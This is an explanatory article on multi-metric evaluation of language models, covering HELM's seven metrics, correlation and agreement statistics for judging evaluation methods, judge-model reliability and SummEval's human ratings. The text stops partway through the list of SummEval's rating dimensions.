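# Evaluating language models on several metrics and dimensions of quality

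## What a single score hides, and how evaluation methods are tested

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. To evaluate one, researchers give it test items, such as exam questions or articles to summarise, and apply a metric, which is a rule that turns the model's outputs into a number. Traditionally that number was accuracy, the share of items the model got right. Many evaluations now produce several numbers, either by applying different metrics to the same model or by scoring each text it writes on several aspects of quality.

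Suppose a housing office wants a model to answer tenants' questions and tries two models on the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the questions contain typos | 77% | 52% |
| Average confidence in its answers | 82% | 97% |

The office can't choose between the two models on accuracy alone, but it can by comparing their score profiles, the full column of scores for each model. Tenants type quickly on phones, and Model B lacks robustness: it loses 28 points when the questions contain typos. The office also plans to have staff check every answer the model is unsure about. That plan depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Model B is 97% confident on average but right 80% of the time, so few of its mistakes would reach staff.

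Drops like Model B's happen in practice. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, ranked third in accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, with 72.6%. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the researchers introduced typos and similar changes into the questions.

### Splitting up a model, splitting up a text

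The housing office's table splits a model's performance into separate measures. Each row summarises many answers, and a measure such as calibration error can only be calculated over many answers. HELM, the benchmark that Liang and colleagues built, works this way, with seven metrics on sixteen scenarios. A scenario is a use case to test, made concrete as a dataset with a task, a domain and a language. Liang and colleagues insist on applying the metrics to the same items. Earlier benchmarks tended to measure accuracy on one dataset and another quality, such as toxic language, on a dataset built for that purpose, so they could not show whether the most accurate model for a task also produced toxic language on that task.

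Evaluators can also score a single text on several dimensions of quality. In SummEval, a dataset that *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses heavily, three experts rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. A summary that reads smoothly but gets the source's facts wrong would score high on fluency and low on consistency. Checklists and rubrics divide quality further, into individual yes/no questions or criteria with points attached.

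The two kinds of splitting differ in who or what can do the scoring. A short program can compare an exam answer with the key, but there is no key for coherence. Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE count the words or short word sequences that a text shares with a reference written by a person. A good summary in different words therefore scores low, and one that copies the reference but gets a name wrong scores high.

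The newer option is a judge model, a language model that scores the outputs of language models. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 judge models on 20 datasets. Where possible, they gave each model the human raters' instructions, plus a line telling it to pick one of the allowed ratings without explaining its choice.

### What "easier to interpret" would mean

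People who favour separate scores often call them more interpretable. That is vague, but there are at least three testable claims behind it.

Separate scores can show where a model fails, but only when they differ. Bommasani, Liang and Lee, in *Language Models are Changing AI*, report that accuracy in HELM correlated, on average, with robustness and with fairness (accuracy when, for example, the dialect changes), though some models, such as TNLG v2, dropped sharply on some scenarios. A robustness or fairness score therefore often adds little to the accuracy score, and is useful for catching these exceptions.

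Separate scores are also meant to expose trade-offs, where the better model on one metric is the worse one on another. An evaluator can only find trade-offs by measuring both metrics on the same models, and there may be none. The housing office has no trade-off, since Model A is at least as good on every row.

The last claim is that raters should answer narrow questions more consistently than broad ones. Whether a summary mentions the date of the election is much less a matter of taste than whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for coherence. Lee et al. (2025), in *CheckEval*, replaced ratings with yes/no questions and found that average agreement among 12 judge models rose by 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The yes/no answers also let readers see what a score is based on. *Ask, Don't Judge* argues that a judge model's single overall score, by contrast, is opaque and hard to debug.

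A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judge models that pick the better of two answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts every time the researchers reran them, but both favoured answers because of their position. Across comparisons shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time, but Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time.

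### Correlation with human ratings

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ones, which is called meta-evaluation. This can overturn a favourable result. Bommasani and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on standard summarisation datasets scored well on ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, but human raters scored them below models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt.

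The usual yardstick is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect). There are three in common use:

- Pearson's r measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter.
- Spearman's ρ throws away the sizes, replaces every score with its rank, and asks how well the ranks line up.
- Kendall's τ goes through every pair of texts and takes the share that both raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

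Take five texts with no tied scores:

| Text | Average human rating | Judge model's score | Human rank | Judge rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's formula is ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of texts and D is the sum of the last column. Here D is 4 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Pearson's r on the same scores is 0.78. Kendall's τ is 0.6, because 8 of the 10 pairs are in the same order and 2 are reversed. A reader who sees 0.6 in one paper and 0.8 in another should check which coefficient each paper used before comparing them.

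Real ratings on a five-point scale contain many ties. Elangovan and colleagues point out that if someone rates 100 texts from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score. A common version of Kendall's coefficient, τ-b, adjusts for ties, but researchers still disagree about how far to trust rank correlations when many texts tie.

### Agreement on texts and agreement on models

Researchers can compute any of these coefficients on individual texts or on whole models, and the results can be very different. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) describes both calculations. For an item-level correlation, researchers correlate the human and automatic scores on each prompt, then average those correlations. For a system-level correlation, they average each model's human and automatic scores over all prompts, then correlate the averages.

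In this invented example, people and a judge model score three models on four prompts, out of 10.

| | Model A: people / judge | Model B: people / judge | Model C: people / judge | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 10 | 1.0 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 8 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 6 / 3 | 7 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 4 | 4 / 7 | 8 / 5 | 9 / 6 | −0.5 |
| Mean score | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 8 / 8.25 | |

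The item-level correlation is the average of the last column, 0.38. On prompt 4, the judge ranks the worst answer first. But its errors cancel out over the four prompts, so the mean scores have a Pearson correlation above 0.99. This judge would be fine for ranking the models but poor at deciding which answers to show a user.

The gap is about as wide in real data. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, averaged results over 30 sets of human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, the system-level correlation was 0.92 or 0.93, depending on the prompt and settings, and the item-level correlation was between 0.31 and 0.39. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, the two figures were 0.53 and −0.02. Their item-level figure compares one model's texts across prompts, whereas the table above compares models on one prompt. Researchers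 use both methods and often don't say which. An earlier paper, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), reports the same pattern in machine translation, where the word-overlap metric BLEU correlated above 0.9 with human judgments at system level and below 0.5 on single segments.

A high system-level correlation can be misleading even for someone who only wants to rank models. It is based on very few data points, as the datasets that Gao and colleagues used cover between 5 and 16 models each. It is also easy to achieve when the models differ widely in quality. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that ROUGE's correlation fell to near 0 when they used only pairs of systems with close scores. Researchers usually face such close pairs when they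 compare a new system with the previous one.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many judgements are categories, such as pass or fail, and for these the simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree. The trouble is that raters agree a good deal by luck. Suppose two raters each check 100 summaries for factual errors, and each passes 80. They both pass the same 70 and both fail the same 10, so they agree on 80%. But two raters who each passed 80% at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a share of what was possible beyond chance:

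κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

On the verbal scale that many papers borrow, 0.375 is only "fair". "Substantial" starts at 0.61.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two, and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label. Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing ratings, and on ordered scales it counts a 1 against a 4 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. The definition of chance agreement is partly a choice. Elangovan and colleagues explain that Randolph's kappa assumes all labels are equally likely. It would give 0.60 on the example above.

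Norman and colleagues show how much raw percentage agreement can make a judge look better than it is. They ran 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, and a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would still give a kappa of 0.70. Their raw percentage also leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

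Correlation has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't show whether two raters give the same scores. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of five AI-written case summaries scored from 1 to 9. A worker who has done paralegal work gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A judge model ranks them in the same order but gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. All three correlation coefficients equal 1, but the two never give the same score, and kappa is slightly below zero. If 7 means "usable without edits", the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

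They then compared 33 judge setups with 4,501 real ratings from people with experience in the relevant occupation. Most setups ordered the responses somewhat better than chance. The workers found 61.1% of responses acceptable, and the judges' estimates of this share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

A judge used for a leaderboard only has to rank models in the right order, but a judge used with a pass mark also has to get the level of the scores right. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports correlation for the ordering, average absolute error for the distance from human grades, and kappa for the pass/fail decision. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges of answer accuracy, filtering them first by correlation with human ratings and then by kappa. Of the 54, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, and only 27 also agreed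 with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

### When people disagree

Human ratings contain errors, which limit how well any evaluation method can correlate with them. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) derives this limit from a standard model in test theory, which treats each rating as a true score plus random error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between texts. A method that predicted every true score perfectly would have a correlation with the ratings equal to the square root of their reliability, or 0.8 if the reliability is 0.64.

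The agreement between two human raters is too low a ceiling for how well an evaluation method can match their average score. Averaging removes some of the noise, so a method can match the average better than one rater matches the other. Uto simulated 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10 and two error-prone raters. When the errors were large (a standard deviation of 3 points), the raters agreed with each other at 0.48 on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, while the true scores correlated at 0.80 with the raters' average.

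Bavaresco and colleagues give "upper bounds" that show how well a single rater matches the combined ratings of the group. On NewsRoom, a summarisation dataset, the best judge models reached a Spearman correlation of 0.59 against a bound of 0.62, so there was little left to gain by that standard. On a dataset of generated recipes, GPT-4o scored 0.78 against a bound of 0.65. A model can exceed the bound by matching the combined ratings more closely than a typical single rater does, but that doesn't make it better than the group.

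Disagreement among human annotators can also make a model judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet label pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, a task that five people had also done. Over the whole dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the model's majority label and theirs, so the model seemed to agree with people about as well as they agreed with each other. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was 0.83. The human alpha there is 1.00 by construction, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but the model still mislabeled some of these clear cases. It seemed to match people overall because of the items where they were split, since almost any answer to those would have matched someone's label.

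When a method scores several dimensions, a score may not measure the dimension it is named after. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes metrics that correlated highly with human ratings of a dimension but turned out to be ineffective at measuring it. This could happen if the more fluent summaries in a test set are also the more coherent ones, because a method that detects only fluency would then correlate fairly well with coherence.

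An evaluation method that does well on one dimension of quality does not always do well on others. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites one study in which automatic metrics were better suited to measuring adequacy (whether the meaning is right) than fluency, and another in which most metrics tracked fluency better than accuracy. Among the judge models that Bavaresco and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closest to human judgments on verbosity, and two open models from Mistral did so on coherence. None did well at judging how engaging a text is.

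## HELM: seven metrics on sixteen scenarios

HELM scores whole models on many test items, mostly with short programs rather than judge models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built it in 2022, when developers largely chose their own tests. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's early model Anthropic-LM had no datasets in common. Liang and colleagues found that the average model had published results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and they raised that to 96% by running the models themselves.

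The 30 models HELM evaluated are now several generations old, so their rankings are out of date. Its methods for computing the metrics, and the relations between those metrics, will stay useful longer for building or reading a score profile.

### Deciding what to measure

Most earlier benchmarks were collections of existing datasets. Liang and colleagues first listed everything one might want to test, then looked for datasets, so that readers could see what the benchmark leaves out.

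HELM's tasks come from the subject areas of ACL 2022, a large conference on language technology, and are limited to those that ordinary users would meet directly. The six tasks are question answering, information retrieval (search), summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and a mixed group of text classification tasks. Nine of the 16 core scenarios are question answering, and all 16 are in English.

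HELM drew its metrics from 32 qualities that researchers study at AI conferences, from accuracy to emotional intelligence. It kept those that an outsider can measure by sending a model prompts and examining its outputs. It excluded privacy because measuring it requires knowing how the developer built the model, and user experience because it depends on the social setting. The remaining seven were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM chose these because they were feasible to measure this way, so they are not necessarily the seven that matter most.

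Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics give 112 combinations for each model, and the researchers measured 98 of them. Eight of the 14 missing combinations are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation scenarios. Calibration compares a model's confidence with whether its answer is right, and a summary has no single right answer. The researchers also doubted that they could alter the inputs to test robustness and fairness and still get a valid measurement. Another 26 scenarios, separate from these sixteen, test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the memorising of copyrighted books.

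### One prompting procedure for every model

Each model received the same kind of prompt, usually a short instruction followed by five solved examples and the test item. Within each run, the examples stayed the same for every item in a scenario. The researchers used up to 1,000 items per scenario and ran everything three times with different examples. In total, the evaluation required 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

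A shared procedure is meant to ensure that differences in scores come from the models. The choice of examples made little difference for most models. The median gap between best and worst run was less than 0.03 for 24 of the 28 models compared. But on NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of examples. Three runs are too few to measure such variation well, and Liang and colleagues warn that some of their comparisons may not be statistically significant for this reason.

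The format of multiple-choice questions mattered even more. An evaluator can show the model all the options at once, as in an exam, or present each option separately and see which one the model finds most probable. A third method adjusts those probabilities for how likely each option is on its own. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the choice of method changed which of two models looked better:

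| Method | OPT (Meta) | Anthropic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Each option separately | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Each option separately, adjusted | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| All options at once | 30.9% | 69.6% |

OPT is slightly ahead of Anthropic-LM with the adjusted method but almost 39 points behind with the exam format. If each model gets the method that suits it best, Anthropic-LM leads by 11 points. So giving every model the same prompt favors some models over others, and a difference between two HELM scores partly reflects how well each model works with HELM's format.

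The researchers also couldn't rule out that some models had seen the test items in training, since most developers had disclosed little about their training data.

### Accuracy and calibration

HELM uses "accuracy" as an umbrella term for several measures. For multiple-choice questions, it is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. For short written answers, it is word overlap with the reference, and for summaries it is ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of consecutive words. One of the search scenarios uses reciprocal rank, which gives a model 1 if it puts a relevant passage first, 1/2 if the first relevant passage comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and 0 if there is none in the top ten. Because the measures differ, a score of 40% on search and 95% on film reviews does not show that a model is worse at search.

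For calibration, the researchers compute the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers by confidence, meaning the probability that the model gave to the answer it chose. They cut the sorted list into ten bins of equal size. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

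Here is an invented example with ten answers and two bins:

| | Confidence in each answer | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five least confident | 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% | 60% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0.20 |
| Five most confident | 85%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 95% | 90% | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25, which is poor. The model is underconfident by 20 points on the first five answers and overconfident by 30 points on the last five. These errors nearly cancel out in the overall averages, which are 75% confidence and 70% accuracy, so someone who compared only those averages would think the model was well calibrated. The housing office in the earlier example made this comparison, which was enough to catch a model with 97% confidence and 80% accuracy but would have missed the problem here.

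The office planned to have staff check the answers the model was unsure about, but with this model the plan would backfire. If staff checked the five least confident answers, accuracy on the five that went straight to tenants would be only 60%. Liang and colleagues also measure this, calling it selective classification. They report accuracy on the most confident tenth of the answers and average accuracy over every possible cut-off. A model can do well on these measures despite a bad ECE. If its confidence is always 20 points too high, its ECE is 0.20, but its mistakes may still be among its least confident answers, which staff would check.

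A model's calibration varied widely between tasks. Cohere xlarge had an ECE of 0.06 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, its ECE was 0.341, although it was the second most accurate model there. A single calibration figure for the whole model would be of little help to someone with a particular use in mind.

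### Robustness and fairness

To measure robustness, a program makes small changes to each test item that leave the right answer as it was, such as common misspellings or different capitalisation. The model's score on an item is its worst score over the different versions. In this invented example, the model gets credit only for the questions it answers correctly every time:

| Question | Original | Misspelled | Lower case | Credit |
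|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | yes |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The worst-case figure is lower than the accuracy on any one version. In HELM's most striking result, TNLG v2 fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on NarrativeQA. The second number averages the model's worst result on each question, so it is lower than the model would score on a typical set of badly typed questions. Even so, the drop of almost 34 points is far larger than the 5 to 10 points that models typically lost on the question-answering scenarios. TNLG v2 was among the three most accurate models on NarrativeQA, so anyone choosing a model for this task by accuracy would have considered it.

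This result is also easy to overlook. In their discussion of question answering, the researchers write that they saw no especially large drops among the most accurate models, apart from some on HellaSwag. Yet elsewhere in the paper they report a drop of this size in the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, which is hard to reconcile with that statement.

Misspellings are a mild test, and for two scenarios the researchers also had contrast sets, in which people had rewritten the items to change the right answer. GLM, from Tsinghua University, was the most accurate model at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. It lost 1.7 points under the automatic changes, but fell from 95.6% to 86.9% on the contrast set. Some weaker models did much worse. GPT-J, a small open model, scored 55% on a set of yes/no questions, but 3.6% when it also had to get the rewritten versions right. A model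 that gives the same answer to everything would show this pattern, because it would get about half of a balanced set right but never both a question and its reversal.

Fairness uses the same worst-case calculation with different changes to the text. A program rewrites standard American English to look like African American English, or swaps terms that indicate the race or gender of the people in the text. On HellaSwag, these changes reversed the order of two models. Cohere xlarge fell from 81.1% to 66%, while TNLG v2 fell from 79.9% to 67.8%.

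Swapping words can't uncover every kind of unfairness, because people from different groups also write about different things in different ways. Most datasets don't record who wrote a text or whom it mentions, but where a dataset did, the researchers compared accuracy between the groups directly. For example, Anthropic-LM detected toxic comments with 62.8% accuracy when the comments mentioned Christians and 54.7% when they mentioned Muslims.

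### Bias, toxicity and efficiency

Fairness in HELM is about whether a model gets things right for different groups. Bias is about whom the model mentions in its own writing. To measure gender representation, a program counts the male and female words in everything the model writes for a scenario and compares their shares with an even split. In the paper's example there are 5 male words and 2 female ones:

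½ × (|2/7 − ½| + |5/7 − ½|) = ½ × (0.214 + 0.214) = 0.214

A score of 0 means equal shares, and 0.5 means the model mentioned only one gender. A second score applies the same formula to the words that appear alongside an occupation. If "mathematician" appears with 3 male words and 1 female word, the score is 0.25.

These scores are crude. They don't show which gender the bias favors, so 5 female and 2 male words would also give 0.214. An even split always scores best, whatever the model is writing about, so a faithful summary of an article about a men's football team would look heavily biased. Liang and colleagues say the validity of their bias measures is largely unverified, and suggest future measures that separate bias in the source article from bias the model adds.

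Toxicity is the share of a model's outputs that the Perspective API, a widely used detector of abusive language, flags as toxic. In the paper's illustration, the detector flags one of three outputs, for a score of 1/3. The flagged output, which few readers would call toxic, completes a sentence about the father of Caspar Weinberger, a former US defence secretary, with the words "son of an immigrant grocer". The researchers chose the detector partly because other researchers had already documented its flaws.

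The models produced little detectable toxicity on most tasks. All had toxicity rates below 1% on three of the question-answering scenarios, though several reached 2–3% on NarrativeQA, possibly because stories contain rougher language or cause more false alarms. But YaLM, from the Russian company Yandex, produced toxic text 15.7% of the time when given toxic prompts, compared with 2.8% for harmless prompts. A low toxicity score on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to toxic prompts.

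Efficiency covers both training and use. The energy for training is the number of chips, times their average power draw, times the hours of training, times 1.1 for cooling and other overheads. A thousand chips that each draw 0.3 kilowatts for 1,000 hours would use 330,000 kilowatt-hours. Multiplying this energy by the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour of local electricity gives the carbon footprint. Many developers had not published the figures needed.

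The researchers estimate how long a model in use takes to read the prompt and then to produce each piece of output. They report the time on the provider's own equipment, excluding delays from other users' traffic, because that is roughly the best a customer can expect. They also estimate the time on identical equipment, which allows a fairer comparison between models. A model can be too slow to be practical for some uses. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the most accurate model overall, needed 0.21 seconds to judge one search result, so ranking 30 results one after another would take over six seconds.

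### Which metrics moved together

The researchers measured all the metrics on the same items, so they could correlate each pair of metrics across the models within each scenario. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in every scenario. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to how they measured robustness and fairness. Both scores depend on the worst result across versions of a question, and a model that gets the original wrong will rarely get all the altered versions right, so low accuracy almost guarantees low robustness and fairness scores. The researchers still found the result for fairness surprising, because earlier studies, using other definitions and kinds of model, had found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

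Unlike robustness and fairness, calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy. On OpenBookQA, the more accurate models were also better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, the more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. Both scenarios are multiple-choice tests of common sense, so the relationship on one task is a poor guide even to a similar task. Calibration therefore adds more information to an accuracy score than robustness or fairness does, because it can't be predicted from accuracy alone.

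Models with better fairness scores also tended to show more gender bias in the text they wrote, with an average correlation above 0.5. The two metrics measure different things, and HELM's fairness score is close to an accuracy score, so this apparent trade-off may mean little more than that the better models of 2022 mentioned men and women less evenly. Accuracy also had some positive correlation with gender bias, which fits this reading.

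BBQ, a separate test of social bias, gave a similar result. Its questions are about people from different social groups, and some don't contain enough information to answer. The three most accurate models on BBQ, text-davinci-002, T0++ and TNLG v2, were also the only three whose answers to these ambiguous questions leaned towards common social stereotypes. With 89.5% accuracy, text-davinci-002 was far ahead of the others, and it also had the strongest lean.

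Low toxicity didn't imply low bias either. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but among the three least gender-biased. Davinci was one of the less toxic models but among the four most biased. In some scenarios the two measures were negatively correlated across models, so a developer who reduces one should check the other.

The researchers found no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency across all 30 models, although they had half expected accurate models to be slow. Within a family of models from the same developer, larger versions were more accurate and took more computation to run. Between families, the training method could matter more than size. Anthropic-LM, which Anthropic trained with human feedback, was the third most accurate model. TNLG v2, which came second, had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

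### Predicting text and doing tasks

Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, and perplexity measures how badly a model does this. If perplexity also predicted accuracy on tasks, it would be a convenient metric, because it can be computed on any text and nobody has to write questions or answers.

HELM compared each model's accuracy on the core scenarios with its bits per byte on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Bits per byte is closely related to perplexity and allows comparisons between models that divide text into different units. A model that gives each actual next byte (roughly, each character) a probability of 1/4 needs 2 bits per byte, and lower is better. Across model families, bits per byte was a poor predictor of accuracy.

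The models with the lowest bits per byte on The Pile and two other text collections were GPT-NeoX, BLOOM, GPT-J (one of the smaller models in the study) and two sizes of OPT. This group did not include text-davinci-002, which won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on task accuracy.

Two differences in training limit what this result shows. Only some developers had trained their models on The Pile, which gave those models an advantage in predicting its text. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, which probably helped it with tasks more than with predicting web pages. The result compares models from different developers, so it doesn't show whether perplexity is a good guide to progress within one family of models.

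Bits per byte was useful for comparing groups of writers. Every model did worse on tweets in African American English. OPT, for example, scored 1.506 bits per byte on tweets from mostly white areas and 2.114 on tweets from areas with many African American residents. This means it gave the next byte an average probability of about 35% in the first case and about 23% in the second.

### What human raters found

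Automatic metrics are weakest when a model writes long answers, so Liang and colleagues asked people to rate summaries and disinformation. In both studies, three crowdworkers rated each text.

For the summaries, they took 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. For every article, the raters saw 13 summaries. Six came from models that had seen five examples and four from models that had only instructions. Two came from Pegasus and BRIO, older systems whose developers had fine-tuned them on these very datasets. The last was the reference summary in the dataset, the one against which automatic metrics compare all the others. Raters judged whether everything in a summary followed from the article (faithfulness, yes or no) and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for XSUM:

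| Source of the summary | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, instructions only | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| text-davinci-002, five examples | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| davinci, instructions only | 80% | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Reference summaries | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |

On XSUM, the references came last on faithfulness and relevance, probably because the dataset uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains names and facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The references did better on CNN/DailyMail, at 84%, but still worse than all the systems except two models without instruction tuning that were given no examples.

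Weak references help to explain why ROUGE favoured fine-tuned systems while people preferred general language models. The fine-tuned systems had learned to imitate the references. Liang and colleagues describe the automatic and human evaluations as anti-correlated. On XSUM, automatic measures of faithfulness gave similar scores to models with and without examples, although people saw a large difference.

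Which system was best depended on the dimension, and this supports separate scores more strongly than if the language models had won on every dimension. The claim that people "consistently" preferred the language models is therefore a little too strong. It holds for faithfulness on XSUM, but Pegasus scored higher on coherence there than text-davinci-002 did with instructions only. Pegasus also scored higher on coherence than several of the language models on CNN/DailyMail.

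Two rows of the table show this within a single model. With five examples, text-davinci-002's coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83 and its faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%. An average of the dimensions could easily have hidden this change. The researchers drew the examples from 50 items they had checked by hand, so bad examples are not an obvious explanation. In the davinci row, the model had only instructions and often copied the article, which is an easy way to be faithful, or wrote something irrelevant.

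For disinformation, the researchers asked six models to write headlines supporting a given claim, such as that COVID-19 is man-made. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how well each headline supported the claim and how much it looked like a real headline. The best model, text-davinci-002, scored 4.22 for support and 4.41 for style. GLM was nearly as good at supporting the claim, with 3.95, but scored only 1.27 for style. In a related task, GLM's separate style scores were also poor, which led the researchers to notice a specific and probably fixable fault. The model often failed to stop writing where it should.

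The related task was to write social media posts that divide religious or racial groups. It had only 11 prompts, and the results were less clear. No model was significantly better than the others at addressing the intended audience, and the ratings varied widely.

### From a grid of scores to narrower leaderboards

HELM reports up to 98 scores for each of 30 models. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this many scores could overwhelm people and make the results hard to act on, but they chose not to combine them into one number. For almost any two models, each beats the other on some scores, so naming a winner means deciding how much each metric and scenario matters. A company that runs a model on phones, for example, should care more about speed than a law firm does. They did rank the models separately on each metric except efficiency, by the share of head-to-head comparisons won. They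 also concede that single numbers are useful in practice, as GDP is despite what it leaves out.

The project later moved towards simpler leaderboards, including HELM Lite, HELM Safety and HELM Capabilities. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) describes another, whose design is far from the original grid. It has seven benchmarks, mostly exam questions or other tests of knowledge and comprehension, and summarises each model with a mean score. The paper mentions no separate scores for calibration, robustness, fairness, bias or efficiency. The leaderboard tests safety with AraTrust, a separate dataset that includes harmful requests and harmless ones containing sensitive words.

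That is close to the arrangement the 2022 paper criticised, in which accuracy is measured on some datasets and safety on another. Mai and colleagues don't explain why they left the other metrics out, but the 2022 results may justify it for most of them. Robustness and fairness mostly followed accuracy, and models produced hardly any toxic text on ordinary tasks. That reasoning doesn't apply to calibration, which accuracy failed to predict.

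The Arabic leaderboard also prompted models differently, giving them no solved examples because all of them had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers switched off the "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and excluded models that can't run without it. The scores may therefore understate what some of the included models can do. LLM-X had the highest mean score. Its developer, Arabic.AI, helped Stanford produce the leaderboard, but readers can check the result because every prompt and response is public.

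Outside scrutiny of this kind matters because small technical faults can distort scores unnoticed. In June 2026, a correction to the announcement disclosed that a bug had left the passages out of some reading questions given to models in two of the seven benchmarks. Fixing the bug changed some scores slightly.

Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" with regular additions, but these ended on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers now maintain the code as time allows, and the existing leaderboards remain online but will receive no new evaluations. The software still includes metrics that the later leaderboards did not use. Its guide, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists efficiency and bias, so other groups can still fill in a grid like the one from 2022 for newer models. They will have to test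 the software first, because Stanford CRFM warns that scenarios may stop working when companies change their interfaces or withdraw old models.

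## SummEval and G-Eval: rating summaries on four dimensions

ROUGE-2, HELM's accuracy measure for summaries, can't show whether a summary is coherent or factually correct. Judge models can score these dimensions, and researchers often test the judges against SummEval's human ratings, so quirks in that dataset affect many published results.

### How people rated 1,600 summaries

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 news articles at random from CNN/DailyMail and collected summaries of them from 16 models of 2017 to 2019. Eight people rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

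- Coherence is about the summary as a whole. The sentences should build on one another and not read like a heap of related facts.
- Consistency is about the facts. The article should support every statement, and raters had to penalise invented ones.
- Fluency is about each sentence on its own, which should have no errors of grammar, formatting or capitalisation.
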